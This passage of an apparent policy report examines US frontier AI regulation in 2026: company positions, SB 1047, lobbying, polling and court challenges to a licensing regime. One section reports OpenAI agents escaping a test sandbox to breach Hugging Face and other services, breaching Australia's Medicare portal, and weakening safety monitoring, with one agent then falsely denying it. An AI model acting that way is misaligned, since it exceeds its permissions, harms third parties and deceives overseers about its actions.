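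The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal specifies no initial limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI is therefore proposing a threshold again, but this time without an agency to enforce it.

### Anthropic: from disclosure to a veto

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers and produce pointless paperwork. It supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois instead. The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview changed its position. In June 2026 the company proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model only on those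 grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that risk prevention needs time to catch up with capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Its five principles for legislation include evaluators inside companies with employee-level access and a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

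Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with a limit based on loss. First, it would miss much of what makes a model capable, because loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve problems. Second, companies could easily game the limit. Third, it would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict.

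The two companies now agree that limits are needed but disagree on how to measure them. Legislators who wanted to use a capability threshold would have to answer Kaplan's objections.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, doubts that either company should set the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

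### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and the investors

| | Earlier position | More recent position |
|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Existing agencies should regulate AI with help from NIST, with no "Department of AI" (2023) | A national law that overrides state laws (2025), and voluntary testing by CAISI (2026) |
| **Microsoft** | A new agency should license the most capable models and the data centres that run them (2023) | Voluntary testing by CAISI (2026) |
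| **Meta** | Developers should be free to publish model weights (2023) | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice (2025), then drafted the White House accord (2026) |
| **Nvidia** | State-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt (2025) | Signed the accord (2026) |

Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, so a rule that slowed training could reduce its sales even if the rule did not apply to Nvidia. Microsoft's 2023 position was as strict as Altman's, but the company has not made licensing a priority since.

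The most active investors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns stakes in many AI start-ups. They want light rules and a single national standard. Developers that publish their models' weights, such as France's Mistral, have a further reason to resist approval requirements. They can't control what people do with a model after downloading it, so they fear any rule that holds them responsible for how it is used.

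### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 showed which companies would accept a binding safety law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train.

Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers.

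The early version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to issue guidance and review developers' certifications. The Division would not have approved models, because the developer would still have judged the risk itself. Amendments in August 2024 removed it:

| | Before the August amendments | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **State body** | Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board in an existing agency |
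| **Developer's duty** | "Reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| **False statements to the state** | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| **Penalties before any harm** | Available to the attorney general | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| **Companies that modify a model** | Covered above a computing threshold | Covered only if they also spend over $10 million |

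Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a letter that July, including removing the Division and reducing enforcement before harm occurs. After the amendments, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two years later, it was asking Congress for much stronger regulatory powers than those it had helped remove.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to handle the issue, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models. Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and business associations campaigned against it, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Musk supported the bill, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

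Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Most corporate opponents had made nearly the opposite objection, that the bill demanded too much. He may have agreed with them privately, but his veto message does not establish that. The August amendments are better evidence of corporate influence, because changes in the text match one company's written requests.

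### What the companies spend

American companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. From 2023 to 2024, OpenAI's total rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, though much of that was for lobbying on subjects other than AI. The reports list the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each.

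Election spending is much larger. Most of it comes from super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The Next Web's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts the AI groups' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the biggest network. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. It campaigns for a "national regulatory framework", a phrase the news site NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. In its official report for the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) said it had received $25.2 million, paid out $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. By the end of June it had $31.5 million, after moving $20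 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave a nonprofit in that network $20 million, so AI money funds both sides. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, although Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Through June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

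### How their candidates fared

Both camps lost expensive races. The dollar figures for the last three contests below come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Contest | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
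| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

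Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress when Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was defeated. But the network didn't get a friendlier member in his place, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries, the AI groups became cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

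### What election results can show about influence

A group can have a high win rate without changing any result. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway, it should expect 38 to win. The crypto industry's Fairshake network, the model for the AI groups, claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

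A candidate's loss doesn't prove that the groups lack influence either, because they may have backed candidates who were already behind. Measuring the effect of their money would require comparing similar races with and without it, which is hard because the groups don't choose races at random.

Money can also influence legislators once they are in office. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the request described the people attending as donors, senior staff or members were three to four times as likely to meet them. This shows that donations buy access, though not that access changes votes. A large fund can also deter legislators from sponsoring a bill, which election results would not reveal. That threat is probably weaker after the November election, and the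 three strongest Commerce bills appeared within a month of it.

### Do large companies block regulation or seek it?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation themselves and that it mainly benefits them. A government can do things for companies that they can't do alone, such as keeping out competitors. Like James Q. Wilson after him, Stigler expected companies to organise more readily than voters. Politicians need votes and money, so they supply the rules that companies want. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers used more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

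Regulatory capture can also mean that an industry weakens the rules, which Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call "corrosive capture" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Critics accuse AI companies both of blocking regulation and of seeking it to shut out smaller rivals. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* quotes Vice President JD Vance making the second accusation in a February 2025 speech in Paris, where he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

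The licences that OpenAI and Microsoft requested in 2023 fit Vance's claim, but SB 1047 doesn't. Its $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up, so the largest developers would have borne most of the cost. The bill would have been little use to a company trying to burden its small competitors. A company that wanted to be regulated for safety's sake had more reason to support it, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Up to 2025, a wish to block regulation explains more of what the large companies did than a wish to exclude competitors does.

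Anthropic is harder to classify because sincere concern and commercial advantage both give it reason to support regulation. A computing threshold would mostly affect its few direct competitors, the companies it has most reason to slow down, and a speed limit could preserve its lead. But the same rules would also restrict Anthropic, and it has already accepted a delay that no law requires. Its support for regulation therefore doesn't show which motive matters more. Its response to a rule that burdened it more than OpenAI or Google would be better evidence.

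### Who got to see the White House framework

The review framework the administration completed in August is the clearest recent example of an incumbent advantage. Officials previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

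A company that has seen the framework can plan its tests and release dates around it, while start-ups that haven't seen it have to guess, as do their investors. The harm may be small at first, because few small developers can build a model with the cyber capabilities that the order covers. But small developers also can't find out how close they are to the threshold.

This gives large companies an advantage, but it fits Stigler's theory only if the industry sought it, and no public evidence shows that the companies asked officials to exclude anyone. Officials may simply have contacted the developers whose models they expected to review. Either way, publishing the framework would remove most of the advantage.

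### Thresholds and the problem of open weights

Approval requirements tend to favour large companies because compliance has fixed costs. A review that costs the developer $5 million would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. The usual reply is that a law can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did with its cost threshold and SB 53 does with its revenue test for the heaviest duties. A well-chosen threshold mostly resolves the objection about compliance costs.

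It does less for companies that build on open-weight models. If a regulator refuses to let Meta publish the weights of a large new model, Meta can still sell access to a version on its own servers, with safeguards and monitoring. But a start-up that planned to download and adapt the model no longer can, even though the law exempts the start-up itself. This helps explain why so many small companies opposed SB 1047.

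The regulator would have good reason to be stricter about weights, however, since nobody can recall them once they are released. Officials would have to judge what the model could do after other people had removed its safeguards, as well as what it does during testing. They could reduce the damage to competition by first approving access through the developer's servers, then approving the release of weights once outsiders had studied the model. Start-ups would still have to wait for the weights and would depend on a larger company in the meantime.

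## Have AI incidents and public opinion changed the politics?

The AI incidents of 2026 gave Congress a new reason to discuss frontier models, but by early December they had not led to a federal law. Before the incidents, most Americans already wanted the government to regulate AI, but few of them choose candidates based on the issue, which is the main reason such large majorities have had so little effect.

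### What happened, and who found out

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. By 22 July, OpenAI had said that its models breached the platform on their own during an internal security test (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*). The SC Media UK headline *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* suggests that people knew of an intruder before they knew who it was. About a week later, OpenAI disclosed that the software had also got into four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

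In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

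By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported.

| | Harm | How the public learned | Official response |
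|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Unauthorised access to the platform and four other services | OpenAI's disclosures in July | A bill in the House, and formal questions from the EU AI Office |
| **Australian Medicare** | Unauthorised access, with minor direct effects | Disclosure about three months later | Condemnation by the prime minister, and plans for tougher rules |
| **OpenAI's published cases** | Varied, including weaker monitoring inside the company | OpenAI's own reports | An EU request for the number of incidents and the changes made since |

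Most information about AI incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. A developer that publishes 19 cases can look worse than one that publishes none, so the counts are a poor way to compare companies, and publishing them puts a developer at a political disadvantage.

The Hugging Face case also matters for the choice between the bills. The escape happened during an internal test, so MONITOR's licence would have come too late to prevent it, while SAFE at least covers that period.

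### Did the incidents act as focusing events?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement |
| 22 July | News of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach |
| 23 July | News of the AI Kill Switch bill in the House |
| 30 July | News of the four other services |
| Early September | Current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees warn of existential risks |
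| 14–15 September | Trump calls the alarm a hoax, while Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord, and Cruz blocks Warner's bill |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers |
| 2–3 December | The SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act appear |

The June order followed Mythos, whose capabilities had alarmed officials before anyone had shown that it had done harm. The order came too early to be a response to the Hugging Face breach.

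The Hugging Face breach is the incident that comes closest to what Birkland calls a focusing event, since the public and officials learned of it suddenly and at about the same time. The kill switch bill followed almost at once, and *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a response. Its sponsors are unlikely to have written it from scratch in a day or two, so the breach probably gave them an occasion to introduce something they already had in mind. The Medicare breach was disclosed only months later, so it lacked that suddenness. OpenAI's other cases came out in batches, much as news of dinitrophenol injuries did in the 1930s, and that news did not move the drug bill forward.

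Congress was more active on AI in September than in July, and Solender links this to the employees' warnings. Within a week, Representatives Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, were founding a caucus that aims to start work on a federal framework. Lieu was privately urging Democratic leaders to create a select committee. These lawmakers could now cite concrete incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks, but they had introduced their bill a year earlier.

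So the agenda changed, with Senate leaders negotiating over blocking power for the first time and members of both parties putting their names to bills. The law did not change, because Paul objected to the kill switch bill, the Senate talks stalled, and the September accord was voluntary. American legislators had to start by proposing the powers, whereas Europe's AI Act had been law since 2024. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, soon after the Hugging Face news, so the Office could send formal questions without waiting for new legislation.

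A disaster improves a bill's chances but doesn't guarantee that it passes, so even a worse AI incident might not have been enough. Solender notes that Congress tends to cooperate after crises, and one example is the gun safety law of 2022, which came a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. But after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, a bill to expand background checks failed in the Senate the following April. It got 54 of the 60 votes it needed, although around nine in ten Americans supported expanding the checks. Both shootings did far more visible harm than any of the AI incidents.

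### What people say they want

The large majorities in recent polls come from different questions, and only some of them are about approval before release:

| Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Federal authority to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% |
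| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% |
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | A government test before decision-making AI goes into use | 79% |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, reported October 2026 | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute | A formal government review before wide release | 68% |
| January 2022 poll | FDA-like pre-approval of certain AI systems | 52% |

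Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, the week after the Commerce Department restricted Fable. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, also asked what companies should do about the pace of development; 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The figure for an agency is from MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

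*Frontier AI Regulation*, quoted by the AI Now Institute, reports that 52% supported pre-approval by a regulator in 2022. Verasight later found 89% support for third-party review, but the 37-point difference does not reliably measure a change in opinion, because such a review need not include a veto. Verasight's answers also add up to 100% without anyone undecided. When the same survey asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes and reported "not sure" as an answer, 35% chose it and 49% chose the government. That 49% is lower than the 2022 figure, although it too answers a different question.

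Answers to repeated poll questions are a better guide to change, and they have changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before Mythos and the Hugging Face breach. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found 81% support for government tests in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The incidents of 2026 may have made people more worried, but demand for regulation predates them.

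Party differences also depend on the question. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger rules. In that survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The gap was wider for a formal review before release, which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. When pollsters asked simply about "regulating AI" in March, support was lower, at 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

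### Does support survive a mention of the costs?

Polls find support for AI safety even when the question mentions a tradeoff, which is a stronger test than asking about safety alone. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, and 86% were in favor and 9% opposed. Gallup found the same preference with similar wording. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

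Competition with China does not seem to outweigh public support for AI safety either. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026), published four days before the election, reported that voters in those states put safety measures ahead of winning the AI race.

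The most careful test of public opinion is the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its 1,202 adult respondents received a briefing and the strongest arguments from both sides, which experts from each side had checked. Between 59% and 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use.

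Every respondent saw both sets of arguments, so the survey shows that support can survive criticism but not how much the criticism reduces it. Measuring that would require showing the criticism to a random half of the respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's. The survey was also about AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, where people can easily imagine being affected themselves. It described one drawback mildly, as "slower development", and did not ask whether people would accept a year's delay to a model that could help find cancer drugs, or a higher chance that a Chinese company releases the equivalent first.

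### Why legislators can ignore an 86% majority

AI is near the bottom of voters' priorities. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named it the country's biggest issue and 3% the second biggest, while 29% put the cost of living first. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in contested districts chose AI as a top priority for Congress.

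Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race and 1% of them, or 3,000, care about AI more than any other issue. If all 3,000 switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. That could decide a close race, but most members win by more than that, and many of the 3,000 would have voted the same way anyway.

Congressional staff had reached a similar conclusion. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior aides, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms.

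Congress can still pass laws on issues that few voters prioritise. Taxes and education also got 1% in Puck's survey, and Congress legislates on taxes regularly. When few voters follow an issue, organised groups have more influence over what a bill contains, which makes the companies' lobbying more important but also helps the safety groups.

The polls give legislators little guidance on what to pass. "Independent safety standards" could describe MONITOR's licence or FRONTIER's private audits. A senator who opposes both could point to the September accord, which promises outside auditors, and say that the public already has what it asked for. Verasight's question about blocking power describes a system "found to pose a risk", so it doesn't cover the harder cases, in which officials and developers disagree about whether there is a risk. There was such a dispute in June, and when Verasight asked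 who was better placed to judge whether Anthropic's model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted the company more.

Voters' views could also follow their party leaders'. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, begun ten days after Trump called the alarm over AI a hoax, in which 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast. Trump had not persuaded most of his own party by then, though little time had passed. Opinion on AI may be heading toward the partisan split already visible on international cooperation. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

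So far, neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This means that either party could gain support by acting, but also that neither has yet lost much by doing nothing.

### What the midterms showed

After the election, Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when he asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 ballot contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 in favour of it. The exception was in Harwood, North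 Dakota.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in its exit polls. This finding and Buchanan's can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. The leading issues in the national exit poll were the economy (39%) and the state of democracy (33%), according to Nazworth's *Did Voters Care About Democracy?* (2026).

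The new Democratic majorities are the biggest change in the prospects for an AI regulator, but prices and Trump seem to have contributed more to them than AI did. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and CBS News found that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. That does not show that the issue changed their votes, since many of them would have voted for Democrats anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, and still voted Republican.

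Opposition to data centres is also a weak mandate for testing models. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some told Buchanan that the buildings were "soulless". A member of Congress can satisfy them by opposing local construction without taking a position on who should evaluate a frontier model. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI had done than about a world moving out of their control. An approval system might address that feeling, but so might a jobs programme or a tax on AI companies.

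### Will the attention last?

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, gradually realises how much a solution would cost, and loses interest. Public concern about AI could follow the same cycle. The incidents did little visible harm, and a twentieth disclosure from OpenAI will probably get less coverage than the first. The September talks lost momentum within weeks. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, thinks the companies' money will keep Congress from acting against them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek.

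There is also good evidence for a lasting shift. Support for regulation was high before 2026 and has stayed high in both parties, so it does not depend on a recent scare. The strongest Commerce bills came out in December, almost three months after the panic said to have produced them. People also keep finding new reasons to notice AI, from power bills to lay-offs. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, said at a Newsweek event that AI was only beginning to drive elections. He wants a dedicated agency that can evaluate systems before deployment.

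Public interest in AI as a whole will probably outlast interest in testing frontier models. Voters can see a data centre or a lost job, but they hear about a failed safety test only if someone publishes it. Supporters of a regulator will therefore depend heavily on new incidents and on the few legislators who already care. Downs also thought that agencies and programmes created during a period of public attention tend to survive after it ends. A short burst of attention could therefore be enough to establish an AI regulator, provided that a bill is ready and the president does not veto it.

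## Would a US approval system survive in court?

A carefully written statute would probably survive, but an approval system that a president built from existing powers probably would not. No American court has ruled on either. Congress has never required approval for AI models, and the Commerce Department's demand that Anthropic get a licence lasted only 18 days. Predictions therefore rely on older cases about encryption, film censorship, power plants and driving licences.

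### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so a developer could begin by arguing that its model, or what the model writes, is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss in readable code, but not weights, which only a machine can use. They expect text that someone produces with a model to count as that person's speech, but don't expect the model to have speech rights of its own.

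The distinction between code and weights comes from a case in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required him to get an arms export licence. A district court and then an appeals court sided with him. The appeals court treated source code, which programmers read, as protected expression, but did not extend that protection to object code, which only computers read. The decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

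In a brief in a lawsuit over a chatbot, two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), argued that output can reflect the expressive choices of a model's developers as well as its users, and that users have a right to receive it. If the groups are right, a regulator that makes a company retrain its model may be interfering with the company's expression. The judge had already declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The issue came up again in October 2026, when a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

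The disagreement matters most for open weights. A regulator can restrict a service on a company's servers without restricting publication, but it can't block an open-weight release without blocking publication of the weights. Mark and Scher doubt that weights will get strong protection from courts, but they advise legislators to assume that models will.

### Is a licence a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts are most hostile to orders that forbid a particular publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test associated with that case is whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a district court blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar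 information. Mark and Scher think courts would apply this test to a law that made AI research secret.

Courts would probably be more lenient with a licensing system that has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These safeguards come largely from a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors.

The last safeguard is hard to reconcile with an FDA for AI, because a drug company has to prove that its product is safe. The requirement for prompt decisions is also a problem. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing, which is the kind of power the Supreme Court denied the film censors. The 1938 drug law, which let a company start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, comes closer to what the film case requires than the 1962 law does.

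The government's best reply is that its tests have nothing to do with ideas. Courts don't require all of these safeguards for a content-neutral licence, such as a park permit. They ask whether the rule is substantially related to an important government interest, a fairly easy standard to meet. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital network measures what the model does, not the opinions it expresses. Mark and Scher cite decisions that allowed a prosecution for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software and upheld restrictions on code for making guns.

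A test for biological weapons instructions is harder to defend because it would restrict text based on its subject, so the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. That ruling helps answer the objection that AI disasters are speculative. But the terrorism law covered help to named groups, while a licence would restrict a product with millions of lawful users.

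The evidence of danger is also stronger now. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. After the Mythos announcement and the break-ins of 2026, the government could show a court a much more concrete cyber risk, though it could not show an equally concrete biological risk.

Officials could still use safety rules as a pretext for censorship. The Center for American Progress worries that they could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release, and points to the administration's order against "woke AI". An American version of China's test for "core socialist values" would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

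### Why the statute has to be explicit

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it shift electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law and decide for themselves what the law means.

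No existing agency has clear legal authority to control the release of frontier models. NIST, which houses CAISI, can write standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think that law might support compulsory reporting but doubt it could support restrictions on releasing a model. Nobody tested the question in court before Trump revoked the order.

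A president could argue that courts should allow more leeway on national security. That argument weakened in February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise Trump's tariffs.

*Loper Bright* matters once a statute exists. Suppose Congress regulates "frontier models" without defining them, the regulator includes a small model trained on a larger one's answers, and the small model's developer sues. Before 2024 the regulator could win by showing that its reading of the statute was reasonable, but now it loses if the judge thinks the developer's reading is better. Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly authorizing the regulator to define the term, which *Loper Bright* still allows.

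Congress would also have to give the regulator some principle to follow. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which lets a secretary define "advanced" AI, is more open to challenge on this ground than a bill that lists dangerous capabilities. The risk is small because the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking such a principle since 1935.

Even with clear authority, writing rules is slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Asking ten or more companies the same questions requires separate clearance. Mark and Scher list steps for that clearance that total 208 days, followed by a final review of up to 60 more. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from public comment and White House review.

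That would save time, but it could make the rules easier to overturn. Judges strike down rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", and an agency's answers to public comments help show that it considered the problem properly. NHTSA lost on this ground in 1983 after it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without an adequate explanation.

### Can Congress protect the regulator from the president?

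Supporters of an independent regulator want to stop a president from approving an ally's model or blocking a critic's. From 1935, a Supreme Court precedent let Congress create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct.

The Court overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by 6 votes to 3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the reasoning probably applies to any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies on the government's behalf. An AI regulator would do at least some of these things. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical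 tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim.

The ruling makes little difference to the three Commerce bills, since the president could already dismiss the Commerce Secretary. It mainly weakens the case for a separate commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Trump dismissed an NRC member in June 2025, a year before the Court ruled.

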